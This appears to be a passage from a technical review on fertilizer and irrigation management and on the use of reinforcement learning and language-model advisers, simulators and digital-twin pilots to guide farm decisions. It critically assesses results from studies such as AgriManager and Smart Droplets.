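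The evidence of harm from too little nitrogen is stronger than the evidence of harm from too much. At two of the four sites, continuous maize was still responding to nitrogen at the highest rate, so only the other two sites had plots with excessive nitrogen. In the more common rotation of maize and soybeans, soil that received no nitrogen lost 0.07 tonnes per year and soil at the optimum rate stayed roughly level, but the effect of the nitrogen rate was not statistically significant.

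Modest cuts in nitrogen fertilizer appear safe for soil carbon. On the fitted curve for continuous maize, the soil still stores about 0.10 tonnes of carbon per year at a nitrogen rate 15 percent below the one that maximizes yield. An adviser that only minimized fertilizer could cut much further and cause the soil to lose carbon, much as the Dutch nitrogen-loss policy reduced soil nitrogen in simulation.

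### Is the best rate rising?

Mitchell Baum and colleagues found that the most profitable nitrogen rate for corn in the Midwest rose by about 1.2 percent a year from 1991 to 2021, according to the Iowa State University release *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* (Roepke, 2025). They attribute the rise mainly to wetter springs, which wash away more nitrogen, and to the needs of bigger crops. Science Societies' *Nitrogen application for optimized corn yield in the USA* puts the increase at 2.7 kg per hectare per year, or about 80 kg per hectare over three decades.

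Official nitrogen recommendations have been rising too. The MRTN rate for southern Illinois rose from 192 kg per hectare in 2015 to 224 kg in 2021, and data from 2018 alone added more than 11 kg. Kaiser and Fernandez (2025) report in *Updated Corn Nitrogen Rates* that Minnesota raised its suggested rates by about the same amount after adding data from three recent seasons. A program trained on old trials, or in a simulator calibrated to them, could therefore recommend too little nitrogen.

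Yields also rose by 1.2 percent a year. This shared trend over decades does not establish the yield-goal rule's claim that the higher-yielding of two fields needs more nitrogen in a given year. The two trends also imply that the best rate per bushel hardly changed. Yet over the same period, Iowa State's recommendation fell from 1.2 pounds per bushel to 1, and Iowa farmers now commonly aim for 0.7 or less, so the original figure was probably too high from the start.

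Baum and colleagues also calculated an environmental optimum, which includes the cost of leaching and nitrous oxide. The gap between it and the farmer's optimum grew by 34 percent over the 30 years. Sotirios Archontoulis, one of the researchers, opposes cutting rates to the environmental optimum because yields would fall by about 6 percent and nitrogen losses would fall only slightly. Palmero and colleagues are more optimistic about modest cuts. The disagreement may depend partly on the starting rate, since a farmer who applies more nitrogen than the crop can use can cut the excess without losing grain. Both groups expect deeper cuts to reduce yields.

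### Efficient nozzles and groundwater in Kansas

Farmers in western Kansas irrigate from the High Plains Aquifer, also called the Ogallala. Agriculture uses 99 percent of the water pumped from it, and in parts of southwestern Kansas and the Texas panhandle the water table has fallen by more than 45 meters. Many farmers use center pivots, which are long, wheeled sprinkler pipes that rotate around a central point. Starting in the 1990s, many added dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop so that less water evaporates or blows away. State and federal programs paid up to 75 percent of the cost.

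Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, studied the effect of these nozzles using records from about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005. The records show how much each farmer pumped, with what equipment and for which crops. Pfeiffer and Lin modeled the choice of crops, the area of each crop and the water applied, then combined them:

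total effect = change in water use with the same crops and areas + change due to different crops and areas

When crops and areas were the same, farmers with ordinary pivots pumped less than those who flooded their fields, by about 12 percent of an average well's use. Farmers with dropped nozzles pumped about 9 percent less than those who flooded, so the newer equipment saved no additional water. Farmers with either kind of pivot also planted about 10 hectares more maize, which needs a lot of water, and the overall effect was more pumping.

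This comparison cannot establish the cause, because a farmer who already plans to grow maize may buy better nozzles for it. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used differences in subsidy money between counties to predict how widely farmers adopted the nozzles, and tested whether the predicted adoption raised pumping. This method works only if the subsidies affected pumping solely through the nozzles. They adjusted for the amount of farmland and the fall in the water table, but could not test that assumption directly. The average county also received only $6,634 a year, about 9 cents per irrigated acre, so the subsidies may explain little of the adoption.

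They found that a 1 percent increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised pumping per farmed acre by 1.7 percent, compared with the same increase in ordinary pivots. They converted this to 8,800 acre-feet (10.9 million cubic meters) a year in an average county. That figure looks too high, because 1.7 percent of the average county's pumping is only about 1,200 acre-feet.

Greater efficiency can increase water use. Suppose a crop needs 400 mm of irrigation. An ordinary pivot delivers about 85 percent of the pumped water to the crop, so the farmer must pump 471 mm. Dropped nozzles deliver about 90 percent and need 444 mm, which saves 27 mm if nothing else changes. But the farmer can irrigate 6 percent more land with the original amount. Each useful millimeter also takes less energy to pump, so a crop that needs more water may become profitable. Farmers who had been using less than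 their legal allowance can pump more in total.

Lin (2013), in *Paradox on the plains*, reports that many farmers did expand irrigation onto poorer soils or switch to crops such as maize and alfalfa. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when total use rises, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. The simulations used to train maize policies in DSSAT held the crop and the irrigated area constant, so the policies' water savings may not hold if growers make similar changes.

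### How large is the rebound?

Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Li and Zhao (2018), in *Rebound Effects of New Irrigation Technologies*, also studied Kansas and found a moderate increase in pumping, generally larger on farms with larger water rights. About half of the increase came from irrigating more land and growing thirstier crops, and the rest from applying more water.

Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Efficiency and Water Use*. They show that two-way fixed effects, a common statistical method, can give an estimate with the wrong sign when farmers adopt at different times and the effect changes after adoption.

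Suppose two farms each pump 100 units a year, and new nozzles cut this to 90 in the first year after conversion and 70 in the second. The first farm converts a year before the second. In the year the second farm converts, its pumping falls by 10 units while the first farm's falls by 20. If researchers use the first farm as the comparison, the nozzles appear to have raised the second farm's pumping by 10 units, although they reduced it on both farms.

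Picciotto (2025), in *A Clean SWEEP?*, cites this work as a reason both earlier Kansas estimates may be biased. The criticism does not directly address the 2010 county comparison based on subsidies, which has the weaknesses described above.

Picciotto's own study compared California farmers who received irrigation subsidies with applicants who did not. On average, the subsidies had no significant effect on crop choice or water use. Projects that installed micro-irrigation, such as drip lines, reduced water use, but increases on the other projects offset the savings. Farmers with access to river or canal water also switched to crops that need more water. The evidence therefore gives little reason to count on efficient equipment to save water, though it does not show that such equipment always increases water use.

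Measuring only pumping can also overstate how much water is saved. Some of the water an inefficient system wastes soaks back into the ground, where someone else can use it. Nebraska Extension (2023) says advanced irrigation reduces withdrawals but warns that this may not leave more water for future or downstream users.

### What a cap changes

A cap limits total pumping, so farmers cannot offset their water savings by pumping more. In December 2012, Kansas approved the first such local plan, for an area called Sheridan 6. It allowed farmers 55 inches (about 1,400 mm) of water per acre over five years, roughly 20 percent less than they had used before. Because the limit covers five years, farmers can use more in a dry year and less in a wet one.

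Pumping fell by 34 percent, according to Golden, Rudnick and colleagues (2025), in *Is Irrigation Water Use Efficiency Important*. Weather may account for part of the reduction beyond the required 20 percent. They also compared a small number of maize records from inside and outside the area:

| | Inside the cap | Outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 20 | 11 |
| Water (mm) | 262 | 340 |
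| Yield (t/ha) | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Cash flow ($/ha) | 927 | 890 |

Farmers under the cap used 23 percent less water, got nearly the same yield and earned slightly more cash (revenue minus variable costs and land rent). Golden and colleagues warn that the sample is not statistically valid. Preliminary results on AgManager.info, Kansas State University's farm economics site, also indicate that farmers maintained maize productivity without a significant increase in risk.

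If these results are right, many farmers could have saved water profitably before the cap, but habit may have stopped them. Shannon Kenyon, who oversees the groundwater district, told WVIK (2021) that farmers have always tended to think, "this is what I know works".

Cutting water rights alone may do less. Li and Zhao estimate that a 10 percent cut would reduce pumping by only 5 percent in the long run, probably because many farmers do not use their full allowance. The Sheridan cap is also unlikely to stop the aquifer from shrinking. It allows farmers to pump an average of about 280 mm a year on irrigated land, while the Kansas part of the aquifer gains only about 30 mm a year.

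### The costs that each target left out

The yield-goal rule ignored differences in the soil's own nitrogen supply, so farmers wasted fertilizer or lost grain. MRTN corrects much of this but omits pollution, which harms people who drink the water, breathe the air or depend on the Gulf. An RL designer could penalize the policy for leached nitrogen or, as in the eco-adjusted version, for nitrogen above the optimum. The designer can find that optimum by repeating a season in a simulator at different nitrogen rates, which a farmer can't do. The reward also needs to include the value of soil carbon and nitrogen. Otherwise, a high enough penalty would favor rates that leave poorer soil for whoever farms the land next.

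In Kansas, the missing cost was the value that pumped water would have had if left in the aquifer. Neighbors and later farmers bear this cost when they have to drill deeper wells and, eventually, lose irrigation. K-State Research and Extension reports that more than 93,000 hectares in western Kansas dropped out of irrigation between 1989 and 2021, and falling water tables probably explain part of that.

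Penalizing an RL policy for each millimeter of water it uses on one field would not solve the problem, because the farmer could use the saved water elsewhere. The training would have to cover the whole farm, including the choice of crops and the area irrigated, or limit total pumping. Under a five-year allowance like Sheridan's, it would also have to cover all five years, so that the policy learned to save water for the last one.

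## AgriManager and the transfer of policies to new farms

A policy with a well-chosen reward can still fail on a farm that differs from the one it trained on. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) trained a PPO policy to grow wheat in WOFOST, using one year of South Dakota weather and an Oregon soil profile. The policy yielded 5,976 kg per hectare under those conditions. When they switched to southern Belgian weather from a different year and another Oregon soil profile, the yield fell to 110 kg, although the policy applied 632 kg of nitrogen and 1,130 mm of water. Under the new conditions, a team of language-model agents that had never trained in the simulator produced 6,519 kg with 98 kg of nitrogen and 285 mm of water.

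This is an extreme case, because a policy trained on the same season every time is never rewarded for learning to respond to a different one. *AgriManager*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by a team mainly at the University of Illinois, tests transfer after far more varied training. Its trained language model handled unfamiliar weather fairly well, but in a different simulator it usually performed worse than the same model before any training.

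### Two kinds of change

The researchers distinguish two kinds of change. In distributional shift, the weather, crop or prices are new, but the policy receives the same readings, chooses from the same actions and pursues the same goal. In schema shift, the farm has different sensors, lacks an input such as irrigation, or belongs to a grower with a different goal.

An ordinary neural network usually cannot run after a schema shift. It has one input for each reading and one output for each action, so a network built for 15 readings cannot accept 11. Its goal is also fixed during training. A language model avoids both problems because it reads the goal, the measurements and the available actions as text before each decision. It can therefore give advice on any farm, though the advice may be bad.

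### How the benchmark works

AgriManager connects DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. In most tasks the model makes a decision every ten days, such as applying 40 kg of potassium or doing nothing. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs each season four times. It makes the responses from the better runs more likely and those from the worse runs less likely.

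The researchers compare the model with a small neural network trained by PPO, with a policy that applies nothing, and with a scripted rule based on published farm advice. They trained each learned policy three times and tested it on scenarios kept out of training. In most tasks the goal is profit, counted in kilograms of crop per hectare:

profit = yield − 3.5 × nitrogen − 5.5 × phosphorus − 2.25 × potassium − 0.05 × irrigation in mm

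Water is almost free in this formula. At the prices Tao and colleagues used for maize, a millimeter of water costs as much as 7 kg of grain, about 140 times its cost here. The policies therefore gained little reward by saving water, and their profits may not hold where pumping is expensive.

Some results use a relative score:

score = (policy's return − return from doing nothing) ÷ (scripted rule's return − return from doing nothing)

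Scores are scaled so that doing nothing gets 0 and the scripted rule gets 1. A score of 5 means less in WOFOST because the rule is a weak baseline there. On potatoes, the rule earned about as much as doing nothing. Given the limits on how much it could apply, its average harvest must have been under 1 tonne of dry tubers per hectare, a small fraction of a normal crop. Either the rule or the simulated soil is a poor match for real potato farming.

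### New weather, crops and prices

In the weather test, the policies were trained on potatoes or chickpeas in ordinary seasons and then run in unusually dry, wet, hot or cold ones. The table gives some of the average profits, in tonnes of crop per hectare.

| Crop and weather | No inputs | Language model | PPO, one pass | PPO, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potato, ordinary | 0.10 | 8.55 | 5.99 | 9.35 |
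| Potato, drought | 0.09 | 6.83 | 3.29 | 7.79 |
| Potato, cold | 0.10 | 7.86 | 5.28 | 8.37 |
| Chickpea, ordinary | 0.01 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Chickpea, drought | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.85 |
| Chickpea, cold | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.80 | 1.02 |

The language model beat PPO in every kind of weather in the main comparison, but there PPO made only one pass over each batch of seasons instead of the usual several. With eight passes, PPO beat the language model in nine of the ten combinations of crop and weather, although the researchers ran that version only once. PPO also needed no graphics processors, whereas the language model trained for about eight hours on two of the most powerful ones. The evidence does not favor language models when the farm's sensors and inputs stay the same.

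Profit fell by 20 percent for potatoes in drought and by 64 percent for chickpeas in cold weather. Some of that loss would have happened under any management, because crops grow less in bad weather. A policy trained on cold seasons would show how much more a chickpea grower could have earned.

The crop test used barley, groundnut, pigeon pea and onion, none of which were in the policies' training. The language model averaged 1.63 to 1.83 tonnes, depending on how many other crops it had trained on, compared with 0.42 for doing nothing. Onions account for much of that average. On groundnuts, the model scored between −0.16 and 0.16 tonnes, which is not clearly better than the 0.05 from doing nothing.

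The model did worse than doing nothing in 33 percent of seasons with new crops and 17 percent of seasons with familiar ones. In those seasons, a grower who followed the advice would have paid for fertilizer and water and ended up poorer than if they had ignored it. The average profit does not show this risk, which matters to a grower who has to get through a single bad year.

In the price test, the policies planned 19 years of maize and soybeans in Cycles under new crop prices. The trained model earned only 4 percent more than a rule that alternated the two crops.

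### Written reasoning

The researchers trained one version of the model to write a short explanation before each action and another to give only the action. On potatoes in ordinary weather, the version that wrote explanations yielded 8.55 tonnes and the other yielded 0.10, the same as doing nothing.

Fertilizer costs money, and a badly chosen dose does not pay for itself, so early in training the second version scored better by applying less. Soon all four runs of each season applied nothing and earned the same reward. GRPO learns only from differences between runs, so the model could not improve further, and training on potatoes stopped after 14 to 27 of the planned 200 steps. Writing an explanation first probably kept the four runs different enough for learning to continue.

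Reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping training going. It made no difference in the price test, where planting a crop always earns something. In a single comparison with another model, Llama-3.2-3B, the version without reasoning did better on most of the WOFOST tasks.

The explanations can be wrong. In one printed example, the model's explanation describes 27 kg of potato tubers per hectare as a sign of "strong yield potential" 140 days into a 180-day season, even though the prompt included the information that successful crops reach thousands of kilograms. The recommendation to apply potassium was still sensible, because the soil had almost none left. Growers who judged the advice by its explanation could reject a good recommendation or accept a bad one with a more convincing explanation.

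### Missing readings and measurement errors

The researchers trained AgriManager's maize policy with 15 readings. Its relative score stayed between 4.4 and 5.4 when they renamed the readings, replaced the names with letters and a key, or hid the weather. When they hid soil moisture and the available nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, the score fell to 0.94. The untrained model scored 1.39 with the same readings hidden, and one of the three trained policies did worse than doing nothing.

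These are among the hardest readings for a farm to supply. Few US irrigators use even a soil moisture sensor, and daily measurements of available nutrients are much rarer. The test hid all four readings at once, so it does not show which one mattered most. The policy was also not retrained to work without them.

Retraining may not fully solve the problem. Solow and colleagues trained separate WOFOSTGym policies to grow potatoes with a heavy penalty for fertilizer runoff. Policies that lacked data on the rainfall or the fertilizer on the soil caused runoff more often than the policy that had both, but that policy still caused some.

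A reading can also be available but wrong. Yang added errors to the readings of a PPO policy that had trained on accurate data for Florida maize:

| Error | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, ±2 °C | 11.9% |
| Rainfall, ±10% | 7.1% |
| Soil moisture, ±0.02 | 0.8% |
| Sunlight, ±10% | 0.5% |
| Temperature and rainfall together | 20.0% |

The ranking agrees with Tao and colleagues' test, in which temperature errors mattered but soil moisture errors did not. With errors in both temperature and rainfall, the policy's profit fell from 1,234 to 988 dollars per hectare. The fixed production guide, which uses no readings and so is unaffected by sensor drift, earned 984 dollars. The errors therefore removed almost all of the learned policy's advantage.

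AgriManager and Yang's experiment measure different things, so soil moisture can seem to matter greatly in the first and hardly at all in the second. Yang's policy received moisture readings with an error of 0.02, which is small enough that it could still tell wet soil from dry. AgriManager withheld the readings, so its policies could not make that distinction. It also hid nutrient levels from them, even though they had to choose which nutrient to apply.

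### New inputs and new goals

The researchers trained two versions of the model on different sets of inputs, then tested both on a farm where the only inputs were nitrogen and water. The version trained on nitrogen and water together scored 0.29 higher than the untrained model. The other version, trained on them only in separate tasks, scored 0.44 lower than the untrained model. Training on each input separately was apparently not enough. However, the simulator treats any input not listed for a farm as unlimited, so the farms also differed in what limited the crop.

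Changing the goal caused less trouble. The researchers trained one policy on yield alone and another on yield, profit and saving water. They then tested both with each of four goals written into the prompt, including one that neither policy had trained on, careful use of nutrients. The table gives the relative scores.

| Goal in the prompt | Untrained | Trained on yield | Trained on three goals |
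|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2.21 | 4.11 | 3.95 |
| Profit | 3.03 | 4.76 | 5.43 |
| Saving water | 5.09 | 5.69 | 6.23 |
| Careful use of nutrients | 2.66 | 4.57 | 5.13 |

The yield-trained policy outperformed the untrained model on every goal. If this held on farms, a grower could correct a badly chosen target by describing a better one. But yield is a large part of all four formulas, so a policy that did not respond to the new instructions and kept maximizing yield might also score well. The researchers could test this by leaving "maximize yield" in the prompt and scoring the same seasons by the other goals.

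The unscaled scores give some reason for caution. The yield-trained policy harvested 0.91 of a reference yield when the goal was to maximize yield, but scored only 0.60 after input costs when the goal was to maximize profit. The gap of 0.31 must come from input costs, a smaller harvest or both. For the policy trained on three goals, the gap was 0.19.

### From one simulator to another

The hardest test moved maize policies between simulators. The table gives average profit in tonnes per hectare.

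| Policy | In WOFOST | In DSSAT | In Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in WOFOST | 6.41 | 3.91 | 10.11 |
| Trained in DSSAT | 4.60 | 6.97 | 9.87 |
| Trained in Cycles | 4.21 | 3.05 | 11.35 |
| Untrained model | 5.03 | 1.07 | 10.71 |
| Scripted rule | 2.22 | 7.36 | 10.83 |
| No inputs | 0.12 | 1.07 | 4.27 |

Four of the six transfers did worse than the untrained model. The two transfers into DSSAT did better only because the untrained model never answered in the required format there, and the benchmark treats an invalid answer as doing nothing. Even the policy trained in DSSAT earned less than that simulator's scripted rule, a fixed schedule.

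Each move changed the site, weather, readings and permitted doses as well as the equations for crop growth, and Cycles offered no irrigation. Some transferred policies also gave answers that the program could not read. In one run, this happened for 91 percent of the decisions that a policy from Cycles made in DSSAT. That is a software failure, not evidence of how much the policy had learned about maize.

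The researchers also trained one policy on eight combinations of simulator, inputs and goal, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. On DSSAT profit it earned 6.16 tonnes, compared with 6.97 for the policy trained on exactly that task:

(6.16 − 1.07) ÷ (6.97 − 1.07) = 86 percent of the gain over doing nothing

This policy had already trained in DSSAT to maximize yield. Because water was almost free, that goal was close to maximizing profit. The 86 percent thus measures how well the policy performed on a related goal in a familiar simulator. On profit in WOFOST (with nitrogen and water) and in Cycles, the unified policy scored slightly below the untrained model.

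### Fitting a simulator to real crops

Researchers can make a simulator more like a particular farm by adjusting its parameters until its output matches field records. Solow and colleagues did this for wine grapes with Bayesian optimization, which uses the errors from earlier runs to estimate which untried parameter values are most likely to reduce the error, runs the simulator with them and repeats. They used 6 to 15 years of records for each grape variety and fitted, in turn, the dates when the buds open, the vines flower and the grapes start to ripen.

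Across ten varieties, the errors for the three dates totaled 15.6 days on average, compared with 17.3 for the better of two earlier sets of parameters. The improvement was uneven, and the total for Chardonnay rose from 15.6 to 19.1 days. The records contained only dates, so the fit does not test how the simulated vines respond to water or fertilizer, which an adviser's recommendations depend on. Solow and colleagues themselves urge caution in moving policies from WOFOSTGym to real fields.

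The cotton study by Xu fitted the DSSAT crop simulator to yields from the Xinjiang farm. In the simulator, the learned policy produced 6,641 kg per hectare for 2023 and 7,913 kg for 2024, compared with real harvests of 6,110 and 7,414 kg under the farm's full irrigation. Because this compares simulated harvests with real ones, the differences mix the policy's benefit with the simulator's error. Simulating the farm's own schedule as well would have removed much of that problem.

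The gain over an ordinary DQN policy in the same simulator was 4.7 percent in 2023 and 1.4 percent in 2024, although the abstract gives 4.7 percent for both years. These gains are smaller than the simulator's errors of 5.0 and 2.7 percent.

The field data also covered a narrow range of management. Irrigation varied from 429 to 537 mm, but seven of the eight treatments received 250 kg of nitrogen and the other received 225. In 2024 the learned policy applied 264 kg and DQN applied 300. Nobody had measured how cotton on that farm responds to doses that high, so the simulator's good fit to the field data gives little support for using them.

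### Can a second simulator stand in for a field?

Robotics researchers have faced this problem for longer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which in farming is the simulator-to-field gap. The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small. For example, a policy trained in a simulator that gets root growth wrong might still irrigate well if it does not depend on the error.

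They also describe a way to check whether better results in a simulator predict better results in reality. Researchers run several policies in both and calculate the correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score of policy i in the simulator, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If a simulator overstates every policy's yield by exactly 1 tonne, r is still 1, and the policy with the best simulated score is also the best in reality. If r is near 0, choosing by simulated score is little better than choosing at random.

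Collecting the real scores for crops would take many plots and several seasons. A second simulator can provide a rough substitute. For the three trained policies and the untrained model in the table above, the correlation between profits in WOFOST and in Cycles is about −0.5. Four policies are too few for a reliable estimate, and each trained policy had an advantage in the simulator it was trained in. But the result doesn't support choosing a policy for one simulator by its score in another, and a real field may differ from both.

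A failed transfer is useful because it can reveal that a policy relies on a quirk of its simulator. For example, the Cycles policies that sowed soybeans around the start of April would lose their crop in a simulator with realistic frost damage. Such a failure would be easier to interpret if the researchers kept the site, weather, readings and doses the same and changed only the crop model. AgriManager's transfers changed all of these, so a poor score does not prove that the policy would fail on a farm.

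Success in a second simulator is weaker evidence, because simulators can share mistakes. DSSAT barely penalized a policy that applied almost 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare. Another simulator that left out the harm from excess fertilizer would barely penalize it either. AgriManager's simulators also leave out faulty sensors, late deliveries and farmers who are busy elsewhere on the recommended day. Its researchers do not claim that their policies would work on real farms.

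Replaying a real season costs less than a field trial and puts no crop at risk. Researchers enter what the farmer did into the simulator and compare the simulated soil and crop with the measurements. A large error is a good reason to stop. A small error supports the simulator only for the kinds of decisions that the farmer made. Pilots on working farms have also corrected the simulation with new measurements during the season, which keeps it closer to the real crop. However, its prediction for a dose that nobody has tried on that farm still depends on the model's equations.

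## From simulator to farm: pilots in Lithuania and Spain and adaptive trials with farmers

Smart Droplets, an EU project with partners in six countries, brought RL advice to two working farms in 2025. In Lithuania, the system recommended the same total amount of nitrogen for wheat as local agronomists did. In a Spanish apple orchard, it recommended seven fungicide sprays, the same number the manager applied. The project trained its policies in simulators and used field measurements to correct the simulation during the season.

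A program can also learn from trials in farmers' own fields. This avoids the simulator's errors, but a farmer who follows a bad recommendation loses part of the harvest. For maize growers in Mali, researchers have designed a trial that assigns poor practices to fewer farmers as results come in. They have tested it on simulated farmers.

### Correcting the simulation during the season

Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues, in *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, describe the Smart Droplets software. It creates a "digital twin" of each field, which is a simulation that new data keep in step with the real crop. Researchers call the correction process data assimilation. For wheat, it works as follows:

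1. The program sets up the WOFOST simulator with soil data from a global map, parameters for the wheat variety and local weather.
2. Every day, it advances the simulation using the latest weather and any work the farmer has recorded.
3. When someone measures the crop's leaf area and growth stage, the program compares them with the simulated values.
4. It searches for new values of four parameters that bring the simulation closer to the measurements. These are the warmth the crop needs to reach flowering, the warmth it needs from flowering to maturity, its starting weight and the lifespan of its leaves. Fixed limits keep the values biologically plausible.
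5. The corrected simulation supplies the state of the crop to the RL policy, which recommends a nitrogen dose from 0 to 80 kg per hectare.
6. The system sends the recommendation to the farmer for approval.

Suppose that the simulated leaf area is 3.0 and the measured one is 2.4. Smart Droplets changes the parameters so that the simulated crop would have reached about 2.4 by itself. The correction then also affects how the crop grows for the rest of the season. More simply, the program could replace 3.0 with 2.4 or use a weighted average such as 2.6.

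The correction can still attribute an error to the wrong cause. A real crop might have less leaf area than the simulated one because too few plants survived the winter, or because the soil is short of nitrogen. None of the four parameters describes soil nitrogen, so if nitrogen is the real problem, the program might match the measurement by lowering the crop's starting weight, while the simulated soil still contains plenty of nitrogen. The policy could then recommend too little fertilizer.

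Farmers can also run the simulation forward, using the weather forecast for the first ten days and average past weather after that. Unlike Yield Prophet's 100 simulations, this single run doesn't give a range of possible yields. It also leaves out dry spells, because averaging spreads the rain too evenly.

### Nitrogen for Lithuanian wheat

The Lithuanian pilot covered 90 hectares of winter wheat near Radviliškis. The researchers divided the land into 24 subfields by soil type and created a digital twin for each. They had trained the policy with the reward for nitrogen use efficiency from the Dutch wheat study. It recommended 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare in early March and 70 kg in early April. Local agronomists advised the same total of 110 kg per hectare, but split it into 30 and 80 kg on slightly different dates.

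Some of this agreement came from the design. The researchers had limited the policy to two applications because that is standard practice in the area. With at most 80 kg per application, it could not have recommended more than 160 kg in total. The equal totals are more informative than the matching number of applications, because the policy could have recommended any total up to that limit.

The published doses combine all 24 subfields, so they do not show whether the policy recommended more nitrogen on some soils than on others. Adjusting the dose to the soil is the main advantage that separate twins could have over one plan for the whole farm.

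It is also unclear how far the farm followed the advice. Kallenberg and colleagues report that the two plans had similar "estimated effects" on crop development, but do not say which doses the farmer approved. The Lithuanian field trials were due to start in April, according to WUR's *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years* (2025), an interview with Hilmy Baja from early March. The system may therefore have calculated the March dose after its date had passed.

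### Fungicide for Spanish apples

The Spanish pilot aimed to control apple scab in a 130-hectare orchard in Girona. Apple scab is a fungal disease that can destroy up to 70 percent of a crop's value. The fungus releases spores in spring, and growers spray several times to stop them from infecting the trees. Spraying too early wastes fungicide, because rain washes it off and new leaves grow without protection.

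The researchers added these effects to an existing model of the disease. In the training environment, BigDataWUR's *A-scab*, the policy receives data on the tree, the fungus and the weather, including how wet the leaves are. Each day it chooses one of six spray volumes, from nothing to a full dose. The reward favors preventing yield loss with as little fungicide as possible. In the orchard, field observations, such as the date of the first spore release, correct the simulation.

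The policy's seven sprays fell on roughly the same dates as the manager's. Its total dose was slightly higher and its estimated infection risk slightly lower. In simulation, the policy had used less fungicide than a common spraying rule based on weather forecasts. The orchard manager was evidently harder to beat than that rule, at least on dose.

A tractor-mounted camera also looks for early symptoms of scab, and the system recommends spraying if either the policy or the camera detects a need. This protects the crop if one misses an infection. But the camera can only add sprays to the policy's plan, which is odd for a project that aims to reduce pesticide use.

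### What agreement with experts proves

Agreement with experts makes serious errors less likely, such as applying fertilizer just before harvest or by the tonne, as policies have done in other simulations. It does not show that the advice increases yields or reduces pollution. If a farmer already has a good agronomist, a program that gives the same advice adds nothing to the harvest, but it could still be useful if it costs less than the agronomist or serves farms without one.

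A field trial could compare the two wheat plans on alternating strips of land and measure the grain yield, its nitrogen content and the nitrate leaching from the soil. In Lithuania, such a trial would probably have found no difference, because moving 10 kg from one dose to the other is a very small change. Researchers would learn more from fields where the program and the agronomists strongly disagree.

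Kallenberg and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025, before the wheat harvest, and the published version left a detailed evaluation of yields and costs to future work. The EU contributed about 3 million euros to the project, whose funding period ended in February 2026, according to Mission Soil Platform's *Smart Droplets*. In mid-2026, the project's public record contained no harvest results. On CORDIS, the EU's research database, the progress report in *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers the project only up to August 2024, and the list of published reports in *Accelerating the achievement of EU Green Deal Goals* includes no evaluation of the pilots.

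Newer projects with digital twins have not filled the gap. Potato News Today's *Can a digital twin support potato irrigation without permanent field sensors?* (2026) describes an Italian assessment of AGORÀ, a commercial system that predicts irrigation needs up to three days ahead. The assessment compared the system's recommendations with actual irrigation, so it has the same limitation as the Smart Droplets pilots. In August 2026, the Indian state of Maharashtra ordered a much larger pilot, which will start with 10,000 farmers growing crops such as cotton, sugarcane and onions, according to IANS's *Maharashtra to implement project on AI and 'Digital Twin Learning'* (2026). A pilot of that size could measure the effect on harvests if randomly chosen farmers received the advice later than the others.

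### Paying for each measurement

Data assimilation needs measurements, and Kallenberg and colleagues warn that their tractor-mounted camera may be too expensive for most farms. They suggest using free satellite images or having the program choose when a measurement is worth its cost.

Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, in *To Measure or Not*, tested selective measurement on simulated Dutch winter wheat. Each week, the policy receives the weather and the growth stage for free. It chooses a nitrogen dose, up to a total of 200 kg per hectare for the season, and which other variables to measure. The reward over a season is:

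total = yield − 2 × nitrogen applied − 10 × number of applications − cost of measurements

Measurement costs and yields are in kilograms of wheat per hectare. In the realistic scenario, measuring leaf area or soil moisture costs 5 kg, soil nitrogen or the crop's nitrogen uptake 20 kg, and biomass 25 kg. The researchers also offered the policy a random number for 10 kg to test whether it would learn to ignore it. For each set of prices, they trained ten policies on odd-numbered years from 1990 onwards and tested them on even-numbered years. The table gives the average number of measurements per season and the median yield.

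| Price of measuring | Leaf area | Soil moisture | Nitrogen uptake | Biomass | Soil nitrogen | Yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.9 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 7.86 |
| 10 kg each | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.59 |
| Realistic | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.46 |
| 60 kg each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.63 |

At realistic prices, the policy relied on the two cheap measurements and rarely bought the random number. When measuring cost money, it usually started measuring close to flowering, when the crop forms its grain. In 2010, after a cold winter delayed the crop, the policy fertilized later than in 1990.

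A fixed schedule of three equal doses yielded 7.30 tonnes, 160 kg less than the policy at realistic prices. But the policy's measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kg of wheat. The policy also needed at least four applications to reach 200 kg of nitrogen, because no dose could exceed 60 kg, and the extra trip cost the equivalent of another 10 kg of wheat. That leaves a gain of about 73 kg, worth around 13 euros per hectare at the grain price in the earlier Dutch study. The yields varied so much that even this small gain is uncertain. The fixed schedule may also be easy to beat, because it starts in January, when wheat takes up little nitrogen.

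Policies that could not measure anything had a median yield of 7.21 tonnes, but some yields fell below 1 tonne. Baja and colleagues take this as evidence that measurements are necessary. However, some of the failures probably reflect poor training, which makes measuring look more valuable than it is. The fixed schedule also used no measurements and never came close to such a failure, and the policies knew the growth stage, so they had enough information to learn a similar schedule.

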